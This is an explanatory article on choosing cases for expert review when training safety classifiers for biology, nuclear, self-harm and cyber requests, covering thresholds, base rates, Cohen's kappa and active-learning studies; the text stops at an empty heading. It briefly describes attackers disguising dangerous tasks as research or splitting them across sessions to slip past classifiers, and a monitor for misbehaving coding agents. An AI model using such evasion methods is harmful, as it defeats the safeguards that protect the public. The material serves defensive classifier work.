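# Deciding Which Cases Get Expert Review: Active Learning for Biological, Self-Harm and Cyber Safety Classifiers

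## What safety classifiers do and why expert labels are scarce

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is to break a written safety policy. Companies that offer large language models run these classifiers alongside the main model to catch requests for help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, and to flag conversations in which a user may be at risk of self-harm. Classifiers learn from labelled examples. Crowd workers or other language models can label most of these well enough, but the hard ones need an expert label from someone with the specialist knowledge the policy calls for, such as a virologist or a psychiatrist. Expert labels are slow and expensive to get, so a developer has to decide which cases should get one. In active learning, the current classifier helps choose these cases. The developer then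 retrains it on the new labels and repeats the process.

Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 runs with classifiers of this kind for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that detect restricted biology requests and harmful answers. When one fires, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Anthropic runs such classifiers on every request to its Opus models and on everything those models read, including files and web search results, so text the user did not write can trigger one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's strongest models, describes a two-tier system in which a fast classifier detects whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the answer is dangerous enough to block.

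### Scores, thresholds and errors

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, describe the usual form of the problem. The classifier estimates the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy. The system counts the content as a violation if that score is at least τ, a number between 0 and 1 called the operating threshold. Once deployed, the system blocks, reroutes or flags cases that reach this threshold.

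Developers have to choose the threshold themselves, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. They run the classifier on cases they kept out of training and compare the downsides of each setting. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

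At any threshold, the system makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it lets through. The invented counts below show how many of each it makes in a million requests, of which 200 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,800 | 999,800 |
| Total | 1,190 | 998,810 | 1,000,000 |

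Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 190 out of 200, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 190 out of 1,190, or 16%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 0.02%.

The classifier in the table flags only one harmless request in a thousand, but its precision is just 16%. There are about 5,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, so the false flags outnumber the harmful requests. This problem is not apparent from accuracy alone. The classifier is right 99.90% of the time, while one that never flagged anything would be right 99.98% of the time.

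The base rate also matters for reading test results. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear weapons queries with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. On hundreds of synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These figures are consistent only if roughly 73% of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. That leaves fewer than 300 harmless prompts, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. The classifier did produce false positives when it later ran on real conversations.

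Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. Some developers accept this and keep a safety margin, a band of probably harmless cases that the system blocks or reroutes as a precaution. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It also gave the model's cybersecurity classifiers a wider margin than the classifiers on earlier models had.

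Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better classifier can reduce both, and better labels are one way to build one. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes, built new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research queries (dual-use research can serve good or bad ends), but it published no recall figure, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from a narrower margin. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar drop for a redesigned system, which flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while its predecessor had refused 0.38%.

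A classifier should approximate the true decision boundary, which is the line informed experts would draw if they applied the written policy with full context. In biology that line is blurry. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer safe ones, describes the threshold of risk as "a gradient, not a solid line". Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts it should have refused, the highest rate among 52 models, but answered only 76.3% of those it should have answered. These scores cover the whole system, including the main model's own refusals. The mistaken refusals clustered in themes close to the boundary, where prompts ask benign or commonly known things about risky topics, and were much less common for ordinary biology.

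### Why expert labels are scarce

Anthropic uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to illustrate how hard it is to tell harmful biology from beneficial biology. A request about isolating the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash sounds like poison-making to a lay reader, but a pharmacologist might recognise the research behind the drug. Expert labels are scarce because few people can make that judgment, and most of them have other jobs.

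Liu and colleagues give the clearest public figures on the speed and cost of expert labelling. At Meta, policy makers first label a few hundred representative examples, which define the standard. They then train expert reviewers for about two months, after which the reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week. Many of those labels need several rounds of review and correction, each of which adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred seed labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and raises the cost of human labelling at least tenfold.

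At 300 labels a week, reviewers would need about four weeks to read the 1,190 flags in the table above, and a large service handles a million requests much faster than that. Meta's figures also describe the moderation of its own products, where a company can train reviewers in its policy, but two months of training can't give a reviewer the expertise of a virologist.

Labels from crowd workers and language models cost far less than expert labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had both label German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. The crowd workers, who were paid £9 an hour, cost about 8.3 cents per comment, and the language model cost about 0.2 cents. Even at such prices, 94% of language processing practitioners in a survey the paper cites still called labelling a limiting factor.

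Repeated review multiplies the cost of expert labels, because a single expert's verdict rarely counts as final. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 BioTIER prompts, and Marshall and colleagues put each prompt through three rounds of expert review and kept only those that reached consensus. A language model could have labelled the set for about a dollar at the TikTok price, but there would have been little reason to trust its labels.

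Self-harm cases are demanding to review in a different way. OpenAI notes that in its difficult test conversations on self-harm and violence, the user's intent typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. A clinician therefore has to read all of it, and the material is often distressing, so one person can judge only a limited number of these conversations well in a day.

Experts and developers also cannot always share material freely with each other. NNSA staff know what a worrying nuclear question looks like, but much of that knowledge is classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. The agency supplied example prompts and a list of risk indicators at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from the examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results back for the agency to check. This made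 it possible to build the classifier, but the test examples were cleaner than those real users provide.

Biology has the same difficulty without the formal secrecy. OpenAI developed four scenarios of novel biological threats for its GPT-5.6 models and declined to publish them because the details might be hazardous. It showed them to a few trusted outside parties, whose input led to six stand-in tasks for testing the safeguards. Early recall on key prompts from people attempting those tasks was 93.5%. Marshall and colleagues withheld the name of the one theme that most of the 52 models answered every time. New labels would probably help most on that theme, but only people the developer already trusts can supply them.

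### The active learning loop

Active learning starts from a small labelled set and a pool, the much larger collection of unlabelled cases from which the next ones to label will come. MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a lecture on choosing training data, breaks each round into four steps:

1. **Score.** Run the current classifier over the pool.
2. **Select.** Use a formula to estimate how much each case would improve the classifier if someone labelled it, and take the top cases.
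3. **Label.** Send those cases to people and add their verdicts to the training data.
4. **Retrain.** Fit the classifier to the larger set, then return to the first step.

The loop ends when the label budget runs out or the classifier performs well enough on separate test cases. The best-known selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases where the current model's predictions are least certain.

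A one-dimensional example shows why active learning can need far fewer labels than random selection. Suppose every case lies on a line from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, and the correct label flips at a single point. Labeling the middle case shows which half of the line contains the flip. Each further label in the middle of the remaining stretch halves it again, so six labels narrow it to 1/64 of the line. Most randomly chosen cases are far from the flip, where a label adds nothing. In MIT's demonstration, active learning got close to the boundary in about 6 rounds, while random selection took nearly 100. In this one-dimensional case, the error after n labels shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ for active learning and 1/n for random selection.

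The example assumes that the labels flip exactly once along the line and that every label is correct. One wrong label early on sends the search into the wrong half, where no number of later labels will find the boundary. Both assumptions are less likely to hold in safety cases. Experts often disagree about cases near the boundary, and those are the cases the method sends them.

### Training, measuring and deciding

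An expert can spend an hour labeling training data, helping to test the classifier or deciding live cases. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity validated the cases that OpenAI uses to test its misuse monitor, which are a mixture of borderline production traffic, conversations from its investigators and synthetic examples. When an account crosses certain risk thresholds for biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI may escalate it to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a manual one, and may then suspend or ban the account.

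Using one label for all three jobs causes predictable problems. A case already used for training is a poor test of how the classifier handles new cases. Cases chosen because they are hard for the model to classify are also a poor test, since error rates on them will be much higher than on ordinary traffic. (OpenAI gives this warning about its own deliberately difficult benchmarks.) A verdict on a live case can be added to the training set afterwards, but reviewers only see live cases that a monitor has flagged. A classifier that learns only from these reviews will therefore keep missing the kinds of harmful requests that score too low to be flagged.

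Live cases are also more urgent than training labels, which can wait until next week. While a live case waits for review, a person may be locked out of an account or in danger.

### Why a case looks borderline

A borderline case is one whose score is near the operating threshold, whatever the reason. The usefulness of an expert's answer depends heavily on that reason.

Sometimes a classifier is uncertain because its training data included too few similar cases. This is called model uncertainty, and more training labels would reduce it. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the nuclear classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic found that a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. An expert would also have recognised this easily, and adding labelled examples of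 people discussing the news should train the classifier not to flag such conversations.

Policy ambiguity is a different kind of doubt, which remains when informed experts disagree or the policy does not settle the case. Hakimi and colleagues studied a task of this kind, in which labellers separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. Their crowd workers agreed more often on whether a comment concerned immigration than on whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. Suppose a comment complains that a town has no flats left for refugees. It could be an attack on the housing minister or on the refugees, and two careful readers using the same definition could disagree. A third reader would break the tie but would not make the definition clearer, so the useful response may be to rewrite the policy.

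Missing context is easily mistaken for an ambiguous policy. An authorised security tester and a criminal hacker can send identical requests, and Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A reviewer who sees only the text will hesitate, but seeing a signed contract for the test may remove the doubt.

A case has manufactured ambiguity when someone wrote it to confuse the classifier or its reviewers. A familiar, harmless example is email spam, where a sender pads an advertisement for watches with paragraphs from a gardening newsletter until the filter's score moves towards the middle. Anyone who reads to the end can tell that it is an advertisement. The stakes are higher in biology, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Labeling such a case can teach the classifier about the disguise,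 but very little about where honest research ends and dangerous work begins. Whoever writes these cases also controls how many there are, and with a script can produce more in an afternoon than a team of experts can read in a month.

All of these cases can receive the same score, say 0.5, and uncertainty sampling based only on the score will treat them alike. So a developer with a few hundred expert labels a week has to work out which uncertain cases lie on the boundary experts would draw, and which are ambiguous only because someone made them that way.

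## What the experts are asked to decide, and how far they agree

Reviewers who label cases for a safety classifier sort each case into a category defined by a written policy, even if they would have defined the categories differently. The boundaries between categories differ across biology, nuclear weapons, self-harm and cybersecurity, and so does the information a reviewer needs to categorize a case.

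### Biology

The experts in this domain are mostly virologists and microbiologists with doctorates, along with biosecurity specialists who study how someone might misuse such research. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) sets out three main categories of biological content, which the company uses to train its models, build its monitors and pick out accounts for human review:

- Biological weaponization is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as advice on hiding an order from the screening that DNA synthesis companies carry out.
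- High-risk dual use biology is any help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, propagation, stabilization or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent. It includes work on vaccines and medicines.
- Low-risk dual use biology is general explanation that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. Many of the hard decisions therefore fall between high-risk and low-risk dual use. A student who asks how viruses attach to cells and a researcher who asks why an attachment experiment failed are asking about the same subject, but an answer to the researcher could help someone carry out the experiment. The reviewer has to judge how much practical help an answer gives, and the user's good purpose doesn't move a case out of the high-risk category.

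OpenAI developed these categories while preparing ChatGPT agent, a 2025 system that could carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology helped it map the stages by which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. They then looked for critical steps, which met three conditions: failing at the step would stop or greatly slow an attacker, several kinds of attacker would have to take it, and AI could play a central part in completing it. This part of the job needs a virologist, because a lay reader can see that a question is about growing viruses but can't tell whether the answer removes an obstacle that stops most people or repeats something every student learns. The mapping also suggested that an attacker would have to keep returning to the model for weeks or months, so a reviewer who sees only one exchange may miss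 the pattern.

OpenAI admits that its policy boundaries sometimes conflict with expert assessments, because experts have not reached full consensus on dual-use technologies. It accepts the risk that some dangerous content will get through because the policy is conservative and more likely to block harmless questions. An expert can therefore apply the policy correctly and still think the result is wrong. If the labelling form has only a single box for "violates the policy", experts cannot record this disagreement, and those who follow their own opinion without saying so will produce labels that look like mistakes. A second box for the expert's own view takes a few seconds to fill in and shows the developer where reviewers disagree with the policy.

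The policy changes over time as well. In OpenAI's 2025 summary, the high-risk category covers only self-replicating agents, not toxins. By September 2026, OpenAI said its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra restrict help with improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin. If the full policy changed in the same way as the published summary, a 2025 label on a toxin question could now be wrong even though the expert made no error. Developers should store the policy version with every label.

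SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used different categories for BioTIER, its test of 542 expert-written prompts. Marshall and colleagues divided the prompts by who should get an answer. The Catastrophe Avoidance set has 249 prompts on the narrowest and most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse for everyone except specially vetted safety testers. Another 149 prompts concern dual-use biomedical research, such as general methods of virus engineering. Models should refuse these for the public but answer them for verified scientists whose institutions oversee the work. A model should always answer the remaining 144 prompts, called Related Biology. Ten of the 24 themes in Related Biology are deliberately close to the restricted topics, including biosafety and the general study of bioweapons.

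SecureBio's treatment of dual-use research depends on who is asking, while OpenAI's categories depend on how much practical help the answer gives. OpenAI handles identity separately, through an access programme for vetted organisations. This difference makes scores hard to interpret when one organisation tests another's system. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. If SecureBio used the full set, the system answered about 68 prompts that it should have refused by SecureBio's standard. Some of those answers are presumably failures, but OpenAI's own policy may allow others, and the score does not separate the two. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model called Beam, similarly cautions that BioTIER measures refusal under one specified policy for general users. SecureBio's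 experts consider the Catastrophe Avoidance prompts much more dangerous than the dual-use ones, but Beam refused 62.9% of the first set and 67.3% of the second, a difference small enough to be chance.

Some evidence suggests that developers disagree about which kinds of prompt to refuse, as well as how strict to be. Marshall and colleagues compared patterns of refusal across 52 models. How often a model refused explained 61% of the variation. Which prompts it refused explained a further 10%, and this was related to whether a prompt was practical or conceptual. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Two virologists labelling the same question for different companies might therefore give opposite answers, each correct by that company's standard.

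Marshall and colleagues included a prompt in BioTIER only once its reviewers had reached consensus, and their main text doesn't report how often the reviewers disagreed beforehand. They do acknowledge that classification near the risk threshold involves subjective judgment. Requiring consensus produces a reliable answer key, but it can also exclude cases on which experts disagree, so a classifier could do well on BioTIER and still do badly on those cases.

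### Nuclear weapons

The experts behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier were staff of the NNSA and the US national laboratories. They had to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine and policy. This can be difficult because reactors and weapons rely on the same physics, and an engineering student's coursework may resemble the early stages of weapons work. Before work on the classifier began, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude models in a secure environment, and their list of risk indicators drew on that experience.

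Anthropic and the NNSA could not share their real cases, so they used synthetic prompts. Anthropic generated some to be concerning and others to be benign, so each had an expected label before the NNSA reviewed it. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched these labels and suggested changes, and the two sides then repeated the cycle.

Because of this procedure, the classifier's test scores, including its 94.8% detection rate, measure how closely it matched the labels that the prompts were meant to have, not how often two nuclear specialists would agree if they judged the same conversation separately. Confirming a label is also easier than choosing one, and a reviewer who knows the expected answer may accept it when unsure.

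In live use, Anthropic's classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts sent by some of the company's own testers, who did not know that it was running. This result is encouraging, but the prompts, like the synthetic ones, were probably far from the boundary.

The classifier's false alarms on conversations about Middle East news are more informative. Anthropic could write synthetic versions of those conversations and have the NNSA label them without showing it the expected labels. That would test the boundary more directly and still keep users' conversations private.

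### Self-harm

Psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors may be asked to decide whether a user's conversation contains signs of suicidal thinking, or whether the model's response was a good one. The policy also divides self-harm into categories, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports separate tests for self-harm intent and self-harm instructions. On deliberately difficult examples, the updated GPT-5 gave an acceptable response 93.3% of the time in the intent test and 89.0% in the instructions test.

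Besides the whole conversation, a clinician may need to know the user's likely age. OpenAI applies stricter thresholds in some areas, including eating disorders, to users it believes are under 18, so a clinician who doesn't know the likely age may apply the wrong threshold.

Self-harm is also the domain with a useful public figure on expert agreement. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability.

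The 71% to 77% figure measures how often clinicians agreed about the model's responses, not about which users were at risk. Two clinicians could both see that a user is in danger, yet disagree about whether the model should have given a crisis line at once or asked another question first. They could also both approve of a careful reply while disagreeing about whether the user was suicidal. Clinicians labeling users' messages for a risk classifier could therefore agree more or less often than this. The conversations were also chosen to be challenging, and clinicians would probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

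The review was still useful despite this much disagreement. The same experts found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, an older model, across three sets of 507 to 677 responses each. Individual differences of opinion partly cancel out in an average over hundreds of cases, but not when one clinician decides what should happen to one user.

### Cybersecurity

Security specialists have to judge requests in which attackers and defenders may want the same thing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the examples of penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), malware analysis and the search for new vulnerabilities. A company that wants to know whether a flaw in its software is serious may ask for code that exploits it, but a thief could use the same code.

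OpenAI's published threat taxonomy for GPT-5.4 Thinking handles this with three categories. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that could plausibly support an attack. High-risk dual use covers complex exploitation techniques, vulnerability research by AI agents and large-scale scanning, as long as the request doesn't extend to stealing data, deploying malware or causing damage. Harmful actions are those that enable unauthorised or destructive activity on someone else's systems. A reviewer can usually tell from the request how advanced a technique is, but the text often contains no reliable evidence of whether the target's owner gave permission.

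The Cyber Frontier Risk Council, a group of outside advisers to OpenAI, suggested more concrete tests. They thought many kinds of authorised vulnerability research should remain available when the target is the user's own system, open-source software or a laboratory environment, and the output is defensive, such as a patch or a way to reproduce a crash. They also thought some advanced work might be too sensitive for general release but still important for verified defenders. Under these tests, a reviewer would look for who owns the target and what the user will have at the end.

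OpenAI has since made the answer depend heavily on who the user is. Under the standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a vulnerability is real. Under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a defender's own systems, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The tasks were the same in both settings, so the text of such a request has no single correct label. The expert needs to know what access the account has and what work the user is allowed to do.

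OpenAI warns that users can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools to cause harm, and that an attacker may take over a trusted account. An expert who sees only one request and a note saying "verified defender" could label the request correctly and still miss the attack. In such cases, the account's recent history is probably more useful than a second opinion on the single request.

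### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

OpenAI's figure for its clinicians is percentage agreement, which can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two reviewers who call almost everything harmless will agree most of the time, even if neither of them can recognise a harmful case. Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

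κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, if each had kept the same overall proportion of harmful labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Suppose that two experts, A and B, each label the same 100 cases:

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
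|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| A: harmless | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

They agree on 2 + 88 cases, so pₒ is 0.90. Each calls 7% of cases harmful and 93% harmless, so by chance both would say "harmful" 0.07 × 0.07 of the time and both would say "harmless" 0.93 × 0.93 of the time. Adding these gives pₑ = 0.0049 + 0.8649 = 0.8698. Then:

κ = (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) = 0.0302 / 0.1302 ≈ 0.23

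A and B agreed on 90 per cent of cases, but their kappa was 0.23, which is poor. The table shows that B agreed with A on only two of the seven cases A called harmful. Overall agreement is high because it includes 88 easy cases that both called harmless.

If the experts had instead agreed on 45 harmful cases and 45 harmless ones, and split the other ten in the same way, they would still have agreed 90% of the time, but chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Developers therefore shouldn't compare kappas from sets with very different shares of harmful cases, because a lower kappa may come from worse reviewers or just from rarer harm. It's best to publish all four numbers in the table.

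Kappa is also unstable when harmful cases are few. If B had agreed with A about one more of the harmful cases above, kappa would have risen from 0.23 to 0.35. It also measures only consistency. Two security specialists who have not seen the contract that authorised a test may agree perfectly and both be wrong.

OpenAI does not say what share of responses its clinicians judged undesirable, so outsiders cannot calculate kappa from the published percentages. If two clinicians agree 74% of the time, the middle of the range, and are equally likely to answer "undesirable", kappa is 0.48 when each gives that verdict half the time but 0.19 when each gives it 20% of the time. Statisticians often use "fair" for values between 0.21 and 0.40. If OpenAI meant the word in that sense, a kappa of 0.30 would imply, under the same assumptions, that one of the two verdicts made up roughly three-quarters of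 the total.

Choosing the cases on which to measure agreement is difficult because harmful ones are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five such messages, so nearly all the agreement measured among clinicians would be on ordinary ones, such as requests for recipes or homework help. In practice, a developer has to measure agreement on a set with a much higher share of harmful and borderline cases than real traffic, and should publish how it chose the cases.

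### What to do with a split verdict

When two experts disagree, the easiest next step is to ask each of them for a one-sentence explanation, because the right response depends on why they disagree, and the labels alone don't show that.

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. A tired clinician may misread who said what in a conversation, or a reviewer may click the wrong box. Adding another reader is a good remedy. If each reader makes such mistakes in 10% of cases, independently of the others, the majority of three readers will be wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. The benefit is smaller if the readers tend to make the same mistakes, as people with the same training often do.

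A majority vote works badly when one expert has noticed something the others missed. Two virologists may outvote a pharmacologist who recognises a question about snake venom as blood pressure research, or two clinicians may outvote a third who remembers a remark from forty messages earlier. These cases call for adjudication, in which the reviewers discuss the case or a senior reviewer settles it. Discussion lets everyone hear the important fact. A senior reviewer working alone is faster, but if the disagreement is a matter of taste, the classifier will learn one person's taste. Developers should also save the original verdicts and use those to calculate kappa, because labels agreed on in discussion are no longer independent and would overstate agreement.

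Discussion can't settle a case if the material lacks the deciding fact. Two security specialists can't determine whether a penetration test was authorised, for example, if nothing in the material shows it. In such cases an "undecidable" label is more honest than a forced guess, especially if the reviewer notes what information would settle the matter. The developer can then look for that information or leave the case out of the training data. The live system still needs a rule for such requests, because it has to either answer or not. It also helps to track how often each reviewer uses the label, because reviewers could use it to avoid difficult cases.

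OpenAI's tests of a monitor for misbehaviour by its own coding agents show the value of keeping uncertain cases separate. Staff labelled 21 transcripts as severe and another 63 as borderline severe. The monitor rated 97.6% of the severe transcripts as severe, but only 69% of the borderline ones. If OpenAI had combined the two groups, the figure would have been about 76%, which describes neither group well.

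Experts may also have the same facts, read the policy in the same way and still differ about a matter of degree, such as whether an answer gives "meaningful" help. A soft label records this difference as a fraction. If three out of five virologists call an answer high-risk, the training label is 0.6 instead of 1. Classifiers usually learn by minimising a penalty called cross-entropy, which for a label q and a score s is:

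−[q log s + (1 − q) log(1 − s)]

This is smallest when s equals q, so a well-trained classifier will give such a case a score close to 0.6. That score is a fair summary of expert opinion, and more informative than a label that treats all five experts as agreeing. But whether the system blocks the answer then depends on the operating threshold. It blocks the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and lets it through at 0.7, though nobody may have considered this kind of case when choosing the threshold. A soft label is also a poor choice when the minority has seen a real danger, because it turns a correct warning into a low score. If the experts' stated reasons suggest this has happened, adjudication should come first.

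The remaining source of disagreement is the policy itself. Suppose 60% of qualified experts would say the policy forbids answering a certain kind of question, and 40% would say it allows an answer. A majority of three randomly chosen experts would say "forbidden" about 65% of the time, so the label would depend heavily on who was chosen. With 101 experts, that figure would rise to about 98%. Adding experts would make the label more stable and the estimate of the 60–40 split more precise, but 40% of qualified experts would still disagree with the label.

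This is particularly wasteful in active learning. A classifier trained on those labels will correctly score such questions at about 0.6. If the system's threshold is near that score, uncertainty sampling will select more of them in the next round, and the experts will split again. The classifier has already learned all it can about these questions from the labels, but its scores still look like those of a model that needs more training data.

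When the same reason for disagreement keeps appearing in the experts' explanations, the developer should consider rewriting the policy. A single unusual case can go to adjudication, but if experts disagree on twenty cases because the policy leaves the same word undefined, the policy should define that word. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* similarly suggests that defining the boundary better could probably reduce mistaken refusals near it.

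A useful new rule refers to something that a reviewer can observe. With the advisers' tests for cybersecurity, for example, reviewers consider the target and the output instead of the user's intentions. Sometimes a one-sentence rule may be enough. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's test for hateful content, down from 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate text containing disallowed material, and its policy permits such translations. A line about translation in the grading instructions would probably have prevented the false alarm.

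To test a new rule, the developer can give experts a fresh set of similar cases and compare their agreement under the old and new wording. Half the experts should use each version, so that nobody's memory of the old rule affects the result. If agreement improves, someone has to recheck the existing labels that the change affects, or the classifier will learn from both versions of the policy.

Better agreement doesn't prove that the new rule is good. If a policy prohibited every question naming a dangerous pathogen, experts would rarely disagree about how to apply it, but it would also block many ordinary medical questions. Virologists can explain what an answer would enable someone to do, but whoever owns the policy still has to decide how much of that risk to accept in return for useful research, however many labels are collected.

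## Dividing the label budget between finding, training and measuring

Harmful requests are so rare that experts could read random traffic for months and see hardly any. Using the classifier to choose cases for review finds more of them, but the resulting labels give a biased estimate of how well the classifier works. The label budget therefore has to cover finding harmful requests, training the classifier to distinguish them from harmless ones, and measuring its performance.

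### How rare the harmful cases are

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation classifier. The researchers found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. At the self-harm rate, 2,000 random prompts would contain 0.8 cases on average, with a 45% chance of containing none. A team that labels 300 prompts a week would find one case about every eight weeks.

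The rate of relevant cases depends on whether the unit is a message or a user. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, compared with its figure of 0.05% for messages. A sample of users would therefore contain about three times as many relevant cases as a sample of the same number of messages, but a clinician would have to read a week of each user's conversations. Serious requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably much rarer.

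### OpenAI's 2022 moderation study

Markov and colleagues wanted a classifier that scored text in eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and the most severe forms of the first three. They started with almost no real examples of self-harm, so they used the language model GPT-3 to write some. To vary the examples, they used a program that filled in a template with random details, such as the narrator, the type of text and the writing level.

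Once they had a first classifier, they used it to choose real cases. They drew a large random batch of production data, masked personal information and scored every item. Three streams then selected items from the batch in parallel:

- A random stream kept part of the training data in the same proportions as real traffic.
- A high-score stream drew at random from items that scored above a set level in some category, which were likely to be harmful.
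- An uncertainty stream took the items whose scores were closest to 0.5.

The team then pooled the selections and thinned the most common kinds so they wouldn't crowd out the rest. They grouped items by metadata and gave each group a sampling weight proportional to the square root of its size. Suppose one customer's app accounts for 10,000 of the selected items and another's for 100. Plain random sampling would take 100 items from the first app for each one from the second. Square-root weighting reduces that ratio to ten to one, because the square roots are 100 and 10.

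They tested the method starting with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and a validation set of about 5,500 production items. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, scored 500,000 production items, chose about 2,000 of them for labelling and added the results to the training data. They ran the procedure once with the three streams and once with random selection. The first two columns below are their figures, and the last two convert them to expected examples in 2,000 labels.

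| Category | Random | Active | Per 2,000 random | Per 2,000 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 3.4 | 62 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 9.6 | 198 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11 | 128 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 1.8 | 37 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 4.8 | 48 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.6 | 13 |
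| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 5.0 | 85 |

Over three rounds, random selection would supply about 5 examples of self-harm and active selection about 111. About 40% of the actively selected items broke some rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The classifier improved more in every category when trained on the actively selected items than on the random ones.

The twentyfold gain for self-harm is a rough estimate. If the 0.09% comes from the experiment's 6,000 random labels, it is based on about five cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.19%. The gain could then be as small as tenfold or as large as seventyfold. If the validation set was drawn at random, it also contained only about five self-harm cases for comparing the classifiers.

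A bigger problem for anyone copying the method is that Markov and colleagues compared a mixture of three streams with random selection and did not test uncertainty sampling by itself. The high-score stream, designed to find harmful content, may have produced most of the extra examples. They didn't report how many harmful examples each stream found or how much each one improved the classifier. They put off diversity sampling, which spreads the labels over dissimilar cases, because of the computation it requires, and also left a comparison of active learning strategies for later. The study is good evidence that some kind of targeted selection beats random selection when harm is rare, but it doesn't show how many labels to give each stream.

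It does show the value of labelling real traffic. The team measured classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. For self-harm, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled production examples raised it to 0.621. The two additions were similar in size, so the source of the examples probably mattered more than their number.

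### Finding harmful cases

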